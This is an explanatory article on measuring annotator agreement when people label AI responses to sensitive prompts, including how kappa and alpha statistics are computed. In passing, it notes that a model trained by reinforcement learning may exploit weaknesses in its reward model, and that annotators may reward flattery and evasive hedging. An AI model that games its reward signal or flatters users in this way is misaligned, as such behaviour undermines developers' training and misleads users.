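# Inter-annotator agreement on sensitive topics in preference labelling

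## What is preference labelling, and why measure agreement on sensitive topics?

Preference labelling means comparing or rating an AI model's responses so that developers can train the model on the results. It provides the human feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes that project, whose general approach has since become standard.

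A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This training alone can leave it unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Developers do write some ideal responses for it to imitate, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that politeness, tone and harmlessness are hard to specify as one correct response, and that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write a perfect one.

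Annotators, mostly paid workers, make the comparisons. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. AI models also do some of the labelling. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models as unknown.

Annotators often disagree about how to label an item, which can be a prompt, a response or a pair of responses to one prompt. Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which different annotators give the same item the same label.

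### One prompt, from question to trained model

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs, each labelled by four annotators. One prompt asks what concepts the model would include in a video game where the goal is to overthrow the US government. Response A calls the question fascinating and engages with it, but notes that such a game would need a deep understanding of politics, sociology and psychology. Response B apologises and declines to answer.

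Suppose that three annotators choose A because it is only a game, and the fourth chooses B because the subject is political violence. (The responses are real, but these votes are invented.) Although the majority is three to one, observed agreement on this item is only 50%, because four people form six pairs and only three of those pairs gave the same label.

Zhang and colleagues report that the standard practice is to turn the four choices into one label by majority vote. Here A wins, and the training data gains a record of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The record omits the fourth annotator's dissent, so it would look the same after a unanimous vote. Lambert stresses that the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be bad.

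Often only one person labels a comparison, so the data can't show whether other annotators would have disagreed. This was the case for most comparisons in the InstructGPT project, which used one contractor for each to save money.

The records then go into a reward model. This is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, a score for a response to a given prompt. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

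P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that an annotator prefers A, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. The formula converts any difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 0.5. If A scores 1.1 points higher, P is about 0.75, and if A scores 3 points higher, P is about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2.1 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102.1 and 101.

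The reward model's scores are poor at the start of training. Each record adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice in that record. For a record in favour of A, the loss is 0.29 if the model scores A 1.1 points above the other response, and 1.39 if it scores A 1.1 points below. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the total loss.

Here the fate of the fourth annotator starts to matter. If all four votes went in as separate records, the penalty on this item would be lowest at a gap of about 1.1 points, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75, the actual share of votes for A. If only the majority label goes in, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, and nothing in the item itself tells the reward model to stop. (In practice it learns from thousands of items at once, and they pull against each other.)

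The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that score higher. The algorithm also keeps the language model close to its starting point because, as Liu and colleagues explain, it may otherwise learn to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. If the reward model scores responses like A above responses like B, the finished model will discuss fictional coups more readily with every user, including those who would have sided with the fourth annotator. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels.

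### What an annotator records

An annotator could record an opinion of the video-game prompt in several forms. The entries below are made up, and the ranking assumes two further responses, C and D.

| Form of label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Binary choice | A |
| Graded choice | A is slightly better than B |
| Ranking | A, then C, then B, then D |
| Independent scores | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 3 |
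| Harm rating | The prompt gets 30 out of 100 for harmfulness |

In MultiPref, annotators pick a response or declare a tie, and mark a preferred response as slightly or significantly better. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. In HelpSteer2, another dataset that Zhang and colleagues analysed, annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers then subtract one score from the other, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which doesn't allow ties, but Lambert notes that they reduced the result to a binary choice before training.

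The form of the label affects how much annotators agree. If one annotator records "slightly better" and another records "significantly better" for the same response, they agree on the binary choice but not on the exact grade. Readers can't interpret an agreement figure well unless they know which of these the analyst counted.

Harm ratings need more careful interpretation because they come from a different task. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate each of 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked the top. Participants did not compare responses. Two people might both rate a prompt 80 but disagree about the best response, with one preferring a flat refusal and the other a refusal that includes an explanation and an offer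 of help. Two others might rate it 20 and 70 yet prefer the same careful response. Much of the evidence about sensitive topics consists of harm ratings, so it applies only partly to preference labels.

### Sensitive prompts and contested prompts

Ouyang and colleagues counted material as sensitive if it could stir strong negative feelings, for instance by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. A sensitive prompt, in that sense, is one likely to stir such feelings or raise questions of harm. A contested prompt is one where informed people persistently disagree about the right response. A prompt can be either one without being the other, though people often confuse the two.

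The child-trafficking question is extremely sensitive but not contested, because hardly anyone thinks that a model should help. MultiPref contains a prompt that isn't sensitive, which asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues use it to illustrate disagreement about length. A reader who wants the full list and a reader who wants two sentences can both be well informed, and neither is likely to persuade the other, so the prompt is very mildly contested.

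Many prompts are harder to classify. One question in *PluriHarms* asks which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Its ratings were among the most widely scattered in the study, understandably, since either a graduate student or a person in crisis could have typed it. The question is plainly sensitive, but scattered ratings alone don't show that it is contested, because people with no settled view would also give scattered ratings.

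### Why measure agreement here

Sensitive prompts are a small part of the data, about 7% of prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set, so a single agreement figure for a whole dataset can hide low agreement on them. If annotators agreed on 75% of ordinary prompts but only 55% of sensitive ones, the overall figure at that share would be 73.6%, just 1.4 percentage points below the figure for ordinary prompts.

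Sensitive prompts are also the ones where a bad response can do the most damage. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge how models responded in conversations about suicide, other mental health problems and emotional reliance on AI. Even these experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since two people choosing at random between two options would match half the time, so researchers usually correct for it with a statistic called kappa.

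How a developer should respond to low agreement depends on its cause. If the instructions are vague or some annotators are careless, the remedy is better instructions or better annotators. But the annotators may also understand the task and want different things. Ouyang and colleagues saw this possibility in their own data and suggested collecting several labels per item to find the places where "a single model is unlikely to align to all of them".

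### Agreeing and being wrong

High agreement between annotators does not guarantee good labels, because a measurement can be reliable without being valid. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

OpenAI's instructions to its annotators include the example question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" Clinton did not go to jail, so annotators are told to favour a response that refutes the premise and to avoid responses like "It's not totally clear". Four annotators who had not read that passage, and who had been taught to value modesty about what one knows, might all prefer "It's not totally clear" to a blunt correction because it sounds balanced. They would agree perfectly, and might do so again a month later, but the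 label would be wrong both times. No agreement statistic can detect this error, because such statistics are calculated only from the labels.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which told its annotators to reward epistemic humility, meaning an honest admission of uncertainty. When someone asked the resulting model what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators favoured responses that hedge and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not measure this, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would not be visible in the agreement figures. Other shared tastes could work the same way. Lambert's list of known biases in preference data includes a liking for long responses, certain kinds of formatting and flattery, and the more widely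 annotators share such a liking, the more they agree.

Problems can also come from a single annotator. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. That annotator's labels can be entirely consistent from one day to the next and still not measure what the developer intended.

### Two assumptions

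The process that turned four opinions about a video game into one record assumes that a prompt has a single best response, and therefore that disagreement is error, because annotators who disagree cannot all be right. Ghafouri and colleagues find much the same idea in standard practice, where aggregating conflicting labels is supposed to recover a true signal.

For many prompts, it is sensible to outvote annotators who disagree with the majority. Liu and colleagues use a running example from the PRISM dataset, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. Although the subject is politics, an annotator who prefers the first answer has made a mistake, and outvoting that annotator improves the data.

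Several recent papers question whether disagreement in preference labelling should be treated as error. Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement they examined reflects individual preferences rather than noise. Li and colleagues object to averaging away differences over harm that may reflect legitimate points of view. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) disputes the premise that a small group of annotators with fixed values can represent everyone, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) attributes the problem to fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled judgements.

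The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the question is hard to settle from inside the process. It gives each response one score, whoever is asking, so a lasting division of opinion can produce the same scores as inconsistency in each person's judgement. Suppose the scores imply a probability of 0.75 that an annotator prefers A. This would be correct if three quarters of people always wanted the model to discuss the game and one quarter never did. It would also be correct if everyone leaned towards A but picked B one time in four, out of haste or indecision.

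## How do Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and related statistics work?

Before anyone can decide whether a split vote reflects carelessness or a lasting division of opinion, they have to measure how split the votes are. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of annotator pairs that gave an item the same label. Suppose that two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 sensitive prompts and decide for each whether a model should comply or decline. (All the labels given by named annotators in this section are invented.)

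| | Ben: comply | Ben: decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: comply | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ana: decline | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Their labels match on 40 + 25 = 65 prompts. Observed agreement, usually written p_o, is therefore 0.65.

### Why observed agreement needs correcting

If Ana and Ben had chosen their labels by coin toss, they would have matched on about 50 items, so 65 matches is less impressive than it looks. With three labels (comply, comply with a warning, decline), they would have matched on only about 33 by choosing at random. Chance produces more matches when there are fewer labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures for language data, give this as one reason why raw percentages from different studies aren't comparable.

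Agreement by chance also depends on how often people use each label. In an example from the University of York's teaching handout *Cohen's Kappa*, three observers answer yes or no about 100 cases. Observers A and B each say yes 20 times, and their observed agreement is 80%. Observer C says no every time, and C's observed agreement with A is also 80%. Similarly, an annotator who clicked "decline" on every sensitive prompt without reading any could have high observed agreement with the other annotators if the others declined often.

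The handout also describes a 1990 review of caesarean sections. Panel members judged whether each operation had been appropriate, and agreement between pairs of members ranged from 60% to 82.5%. If each member had called 80% of the operations appropriate but chosen them at random, pairs would still have agreed 68% of the time. The lower end of the reported range could therefore be worse than chance, but we can't tell without knowing how often the panel said "appropriate". Similarly, to interpret the 71% to 77% agreement that OpenAI found among its clinicians, we would need to know how often they called a response desirable.

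### Cohen's kappa

The American psychologist Jacob Cohen published the standard correction in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960):

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the expected agreement, the share of labels that would match by chance alone. The numerator is the annotators' actual agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

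To find p_e, Cohen used each annotator's own label frequencies. Ana chose "comply" for 55% of the prompts and Ben for 60%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose "comply" on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the prompts, and both would choose "decline" on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. Adding these gives p_e = 0.51. So:

kappa = (0.65 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.14 / 0.49 = 0.29

Chance would produce 51 matches on the 100 prompts, leaving 49 possible matches beyond chance. Ana and Ben achieved 14 of those 49, which gives a kappa of 0.29. They agreed on 65% of the prompts, not 29%. The baseline of 51 is calculated as if each annotator had assigned their usual mix of labels without looking at the prompts, but it doesn't imply that either of them guessed.

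Kappa is 1 if every label matches, and 0 if labels match exactly as often as the baseline predicts. In the York handout, this reveals the problem with observer C, whose kappa with A is 0, compared with 0.37 for A and B. A negative kappa means that labels match less often than the baseline predicts. This could happen if one annotator misread the instructions and swapped the labels, or if two annotators had opposite ideas of which prompts a model should decline. It can also happen by chance in a small sample.

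If no labels match, kappa equals −p_e / (1 − p_e). This can't fall below −1, because the expected agreement p_e is at most 0.5 when two annotators never match. The handout's conclusion that kappa can take any negative value is therefore too broad. If both annotators give the same label to all 100 prompts, then p_e = 1, the denominator is zero, and kappa is undefined.

A kappa calculated from a sample is an estimate, and the handout gives an approximate standard error for it:

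SE = √[ p_o × (1 − p_o) / (n × (1 − p_e)²) ]

where n is the number of items. For Ana and Ben this is about 0.097. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.09 to 0.48. That is a wide range for 100 prompts, and sensitive prompts can be scarce. At the 7% share in InstructGPT's reward-model data, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 70 sensitive ones. With the same p_o and p_e, the interval for those 70 would run from 0.06 to 0.51.

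Both intervals exclude zero, so Ana and Ben almost certainly agree more than chance predicts. But Artstein and Poesio quote Cohen's remark that merely beating chance is trivial, since people who measure reliability usually expect much more.

### Fleiss' kappa, for more than two annotators

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between one fixed pair of annotators. In preference labelling, three or four annotators may label each item, and they often change from item to item. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) introduced a statistic for this case. It requires the same number of labels on every item, but the labels can come from different annotators.

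With more than two annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't, so agreement on a single item becomes a fraction. For item i it is:

P_i = [ sum over labels of n_ij × (n_ij − 1) ] / [ n × (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of annotators per item, and n_ij is the number of them who gave item i the label j. The formula is just a quick way to count matching pairs. If three of four annotators choose "comply" and one chooses "decline", P_i = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 6/12 = 0.5. This is the 50% that the video-game prompt got when three of its six pairs matched. (The formula counts each pair twice, on the top and on the bottom, which makes no difference to the result.)

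Suppose that four annotators label five prompts:

| Prompt | Votes for "comply" | Votes for "decline" | Matching pairs out of 6 | P_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.000 |

The mean of the last column is 0.667, and this is the observed agreement. For expected agreement, Fleiss pooled all the labels. "Comply" received 14 of the 20 votes, or 0.7, and "decline" received 0.3, so two labels drawn from the pool would match with probability p_e = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The rest is the same as before:

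kappa = (0.667 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.087 / 0.42 = 0.21

The annotators were unanimous on two of the five prompts, but kappa is only 0.21. Most of the votes were for "comply", so the annotators would often have agreed by chance.

The third prompt has a P_i of 0.333 even though its labels are evenly split, because four people choosing between two labels can't all disagree with one another. For the same reason, Fleiss' kappa can't fall as low as Cohen's. With four annotators and two labels, the lowest possible Fleiss' kappa is −1/3, which occurs when every item splits two against two.

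### Why Fleiss' kappa can differ from Cohen's with two annotators

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa is an extension of Scott's pi, an older statistic from *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955), and not of Cohen's kappa. Pi and Cohen's kappa share the formula (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), but Scott calculated p_e from the pooled labels of both annotators, whereas Cohen kept each annotator's frequencies separate. Artstein and Poesio call Fleiss's choice of name unfortunate and blame it for much later confusion. Cohen's kappa has also been extended to more than two annotators, but that version requires knowing who gave each label. Fleiss' kappa needs only the vote counts, so a researcher can calculate it from a dataset that doesn't show who cast each vote.

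The distinction makes little difference for Ana and Ben. Together they gave 115 "comply" labels out of 200, or 0.575, so the pooled p_e is 0.575² + 0.425² = 0.511. Pi is therefore 0.284, compared with 0.286 for Cohen's kappa.

It matters more when annotators differ in strictness. Suppose Cleo chooses "comply" for 80 of 100 prompts and Dev for only 40, all of which are among Cleo's 80. They agree on those 40 and on the 20 that both decline, so p_o = 0.60.

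| | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa (separate frequencies) | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 | (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.56 = 0.29 |
| Scott's pi (pooled frequencies) | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 | (0.60 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.17 |

Fleiss' kappa for Cleo and Dev is 0.17. Cohen's kappa is the same for Cleo and Dev as for Ana and Ben, although Cleo and Dev match on five fewer prompts. Cohen's kappa calculates the baseline for chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, and that baseline is lower for Cleo and Dev because one is lenient and the other strict. Fleiss' kappa pools their labels, so the difference in strictness counts fully as disagreement.

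Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice between pooled frequencies and separate frequencies for each annotator should depend on the purpose of the measurement. Developers commonly have several people label a small sample, then use their agreement to judge a much larger dataset in which each item has one annotator. This would apply to InstructGPT, where most comparisons were labelled by a single contractor. In such a dataset, a prompt sent to Cleo is twice as likely to be marked "comply" as one sent to Dev. That difference ends up in the training data, so it ought to lower the agreement figure, and Artstein and Poesio recommend pooled frequencies for this use.

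They also see a use for separate frequencies. Their example is an investor who consults an optimistic analyst and a pessimistic one. The two will often disagree, but when both say "buy", the advice is more trustworthy than if it came from two optimists. By that reasoning, if Cleo, who rarely declines a prompt, joins Dev in declining one, the label is probably sound.

For the same two annotators, Scott's pi is never higher than Cohen's kappa, and the two are equal when both annotators have the same label frequencies. The choice between pooled and separate frequencies matters less as the number of annotators grows. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio with 18 annotators, it did not affect the first two decimal places.

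*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports both statistics for real preference labels. Three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 comparisons between AI-written research reports. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and the average of Cohen's kappa across pairs of experts was 0.412. Cohen's kappa can't be lower than Fleiss' kappa for a single pair, but an average over many pairs, each with its own set of items, can be.

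These figures also reveal a shortcut for comparisons. "A" and "B" are only positions on a screen, so if a developer shuffles the order of the responses, each position wins about half the time, whatever people prefer. Expected agreement is then 0.5, and the formula reduces to:

kappa = 2 × p_o − 1

The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and 2 × 0.714 − 1 equals the reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. This formula doesn't work if annotators can declare a tie. It also doesn't work for labels such as "comply" and "decline", because one may be much more common, which can affect kappa in unexpected ways.

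A coefficient called S, which predates both pi and kappa, fixes expected agreement at one half for two labels, one third for three, and so on, for every dataset. For Ana and Ben, S is (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.30. If the instructions had also offered a third label, "unsure", and neither of them had used it, S would rise to 0.475 even though their labels were the same. Scott raised this objection in 1955 and proposed estimating chance agreement from the labels that people actually use.

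### Weighted kappa, for graded preferences

Many preference labels record strength as well as direction. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, chose among five grades: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, and B much better. Plain kappa is a poor fit for such a scale because it counts every mismatch equally. If one person chooses "A much better", it makes no difference whether the other chooses "A slightly better" or "B much better".

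Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version in which each kind of mismatch has its own penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w_ij × O_ij) / (sum of w_ij × E_ij)

O_ij is the share of items that one annotator graded i and the other graded j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, found by multiplying the two annotators' frequencies for those grades. The weight w_ij is the penalty, which is zero when the grades match. If every mismatch has a weight of 1, the result is ordinary kappa.

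The usual choice for graded labels is quadratic weights:

w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

where k is the number of grades. On a five-point scale, a mismatch of one step costs 1/16, two steps cost 1/4, three cost 9/16, and four cost 1.

Suppose two annotators grade ten pairs of responses, and each uses every grade exactly twice. They give the same grade to six pairs. In one case, their grades for the other four pairs are a single step apart. In another case, one annotator grades each of those four pairs "A much better" and the other "B much better", or the reverse.

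Chance would produce an average penalty of 0.25 in both cases. The near misses produce an average penalty of (4 × 1/16) / 10 = 0.025, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.025/0.25 = 0.90. The clashes produce an average penalty of (4 × 1) / 10 = 0.4, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.25 = −0.60. The table adds results for linear weights, where the penalty is proportional to the number of steps, and for a plain kappa that merges the grades into A, tie and B. For that last row, two of the near misses are between "A much better" and "A slightly better", and two are between "about the same" and "B slightly better".

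| Statistic | Four near misses | Four clashes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa, five grades | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.90 | −0.60 |
| Plain kappa, direction only | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. The York handout uses ratings of the physical health of 366 people, each judged by a health visitor and a family doctor on a four-point scale from poor to excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. The handout therefore advises researchers to choose their weights before they look at the data, and to report them. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights, but the handout suggests that people probably use their software's default weights most of the time.

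*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which added preference labels to the HelpSteer2 dataset, uses quadratic weights because they penalise larger disagreements more. But disagreements of the same size can affect training differently. "A much better" and "about the same" are two steps apart, as are "A slightly better" and "B slightly better", so both pairs get a penalty of 1/4. If the developer reduces the grades to a binary choice before training, only the second pair produces opposite records.

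This problem is worse on scales without a tie. On an eight-point scale like those of some early projects, the weakest preference for A is next to the weakest preference for B, so two annotators who choose opposite responses there get the smallest penalty on the scale, 1/49. A dataset could therefore have an excellent weighted kappa and still contain many reversed preferences. Reporting agreement on direction as well would reveal this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses agreement on direction to measure self-consistency, counting whether a person preferred the same response both times and ignoring any change in strength.

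Weighted kappa is defined for two annotators. When there are more, researchers sometimes calculate it for every pair and report the average, as *SHOE* (2026) does for five annotators who scored items from 0 to 4. Artstein and Poesio think it is better to use one coefficient designed for the whole group.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The best-known coefficient of that kind comes from content analysis, where researchers sort texts or broadcasts into categories. Klaus Krippendorff defined it in terms of disagreement:

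alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when labels on the same item differ as much as labels on unrelated items. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) presents alpha as a single standard for any number of annotators, any kind of scale, and incomplete data.

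When labels are plain categories, the distance between two of them is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Alpha is then almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For the five prompts above, D_o is 1 − 0.667 = 0.333. D_e is the chance that two of the 20 labels, drawn at random without replacement, are one "comply" and one "decline", which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.442 = 0.25.

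Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 for the same votes. The small gap arises because Fleiss' calculation in effect puts the first label back before drawing the second, so a label can match itself. The effect is visible with 20 labels but practically disappears with thousands.

#### Missing labels

Suppose that one of the annotators who voted "decline" on the third prompt had skipped it instead. That prompt would then have two votes for "comply" and one for "decline", and the dataset would have 19 labels. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every prompt, so an analyst who wants to use it has to discard the third prompt. Kappa on the other four prompts is 0.33, well above the original 0.21, because the discarded prompt was the most divided.

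With alpha, the prompt can stay. For each prompt, the analyst counts the mismatching pairs, doubles the count, and divides by one less than the number of labels. This way, a prompt with more labels counts for more, but only in proportion to how many it has. The second prompt has three mismatching pairs and four labels, so it contributes 2 × 3 / 3 = 2. The third now has two mismatching pairs and three labels, and contributes 2 × 2 / 2 = 2. The fourth also contributes 2, and the unanimous prompts contribute nothing. So:

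D_o = 6 / 19 = 0.316

D_e = 2 × 14 × 5 / (19 × 18) = 0.409

alpha = 1 − 0.316 / 0.409 = 0.23

The missing vote lowers alpha only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23. The calculation still excludes any item with a single label, since there is no other label to compare it with.

This calculation can't recover the labels that missing annotators would have given. That matters little if people skip sensitive prompts at random. But if the people who skip a prompt are the ones who find it most upsetting, alpha measures agreement only among the rest and may be too high.

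Other coefficients can also handle items with different numbers of labels. *TripleGrader* (2026), a web platform where several people grade the same text from 0 to 10, uses a version of Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights that accepts any item with at least two grades.

#### Choosing a distance

Alpha can use distances other than match or mismatch. For numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference, so ratings of 20 and 70 are 25 times as far apart as 20 and 30. For ordered grades, the distance between two grades depends on how many labels in the dataset lie between them. If nearly everyone grades between 3 and 5, then 3 and 5 are far apart and 1 and 2 are close together.

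Krippendorff shows how the choice of distance changes alpha on a small dataset, in which four people gave 12 items values from 1 to 5 and left 7 of the 48 entries blank. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers at equal intervals. The annotators disagreed on only three items, and on two of those one person was one step away from the rest. Such near misses lower alpha less when the distance reflects how close the values are.

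The R package *krippendorffsalpha* makes it easy to try different distances, since it has four built in and lets users define their own. Depending on the distance they choose, they can get almost any agreement score. Artstein and Poesio asked annotators to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. The annotators broadly agreed on the area but not on where it began or ended.

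Alpha was 0.998 or higher when the researchers measured the distance between two answers as the gap between their positions in the whole dialogue. People nearly always mark something close to the word in question, so their answers were very close together compared with answers for words elsewhere in the dialogue. When the researchers measured positions from the word itself, this effect disappeared and alpha fell as low as 0.122. The annotations were the same in both calculations, so readers can learn very little from an alpha reported without its distance measure.

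The squared difference is a natural choice for harm ratings from 0 to 100, like those in *PluriHarms*, but it counts a disagreement between 5 and 25 the same as one between 65 and 85. If a developer plans to block every prompt rated above 75, only the second disagreement affects what the model does.

### Sets, scores and rankings

Annotators can sometimes attach several labels to one item, such as marking a prompt as both violent and political. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) proposes a distance between such sets that researchers can use with alpha. The distance is 0 for identical sets, 1 for sets with nothing in common, and in between for sets that partly overlap. Among overlapping sets, it is smaller if one set contains the other.

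For continuous scores, a common alternative to alpha is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. It has several versions, which can give different results on the same data. If one annotator always rates harm 20 points higher than another, a version that measures consistency gives the maximum score of 1, while a version that measures absolute agreement gives less. Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa can also be interpreted as intraclass correlations.

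The usual measure of agreement between rankings is a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two annotators put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one annotator ranks four responses A, C, B, D and another ranks them A, B, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Kendall's W, a related statistic, covers more than two annotators. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) uses it to check that four annotators' rankings are consistent enough to merge into one.

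### Choosing a statistic

All of these calculations require annotators to have worked alone, because discussion can itself produce agreement. Artstein and Poesio warn that if people settle on a label together, or consult each other whenever the instructions don't cover an item, their labels can't be used to tell whether the process is repeatable.

The coefficients in the table below cover most preference labels and harm ratings, but researchers have proposed many more. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviewed numerous extensions of Cohen's kappa. If some labels are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is the usual choice for everything in the table except rankings.

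| Form of label | Two annotators | Three or more annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa, or Scott's pi if the two stand in for a larger pool | Fleiss' kappa |
| Graded choice | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance |
| Numerical scores, such as harm ratings | Intraclass correlation | Intraclass correlation, or alpha with squared differences |
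| Sets of categories | Alpha with the MASI distance | Alpha with the MASI distance |
| Ranking | Kendall's tau | Kendall's W |

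## When does a kappa value mislead?

Annotators can agree equally often on two sets of items and still get very different kappas, because kappa also depends on prevalence, meaning how common each label is. Suppose that Eva and Finn mark 100 prompts from ordinary traffic as safe or harmful, then do the same for 100 prompts chosen so that about half are dangerous. (Their labels are invented.)

| | Ordinary set | Balanced set |
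|---|---|---|
| Both mark "safe" | 90 | 46 |
| Both mark "harmful" | 2 | 46 |
| Only Eva marks "harmful" | 4 | 4 |
| Only Finn marks "harmful" | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Eva and Finn disagree on eight prompts in each set. In the ordinary set, each of them marks 94 prompts safe, so chance alone would produce about 89 matches, leaving only 11 more possible. They achieve about 3 of those 11. In the balanced set, chance would produce 50 matches, and they achieve 42 of the remaining 50.

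The low kappa also depends on very few prompts. If Finn had flagged one more of the prompts that Eva flagged in the ordinary set, kappa would have been 0.42 instead of 0.29. The same change in the balanced set would have raised it from 0.84 to 0.86.

### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Real studies contain more extreme cases. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI assistants can recognize when to set a remembered preference aside. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Each test item pairs a situation where the preference should guide the answer with one where it shouldn't. Two annotators checked 200 of these pairs.

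One annotator accepted all 200 pairs as properly controlled comparisons, and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0 because expected agreement was also 99.5% (1 × 0.995 + 0 × 0.005 = 0.995). Kappa is 0 whenever one annotator uses a single label throughout and the other doesn't, however often they match.

The same two people also judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One rejected three situations and the other rejected six, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75% of them, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so kappa was −0.010. But when they judged whether the preference applied, which by design was true in about half the situations, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

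Two other recent papers report similarly low kappas. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track AI harms, reports kappas of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose only the dominant label. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked labels that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but the overall kappa was 0.067.

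### Is the low value a mistake?

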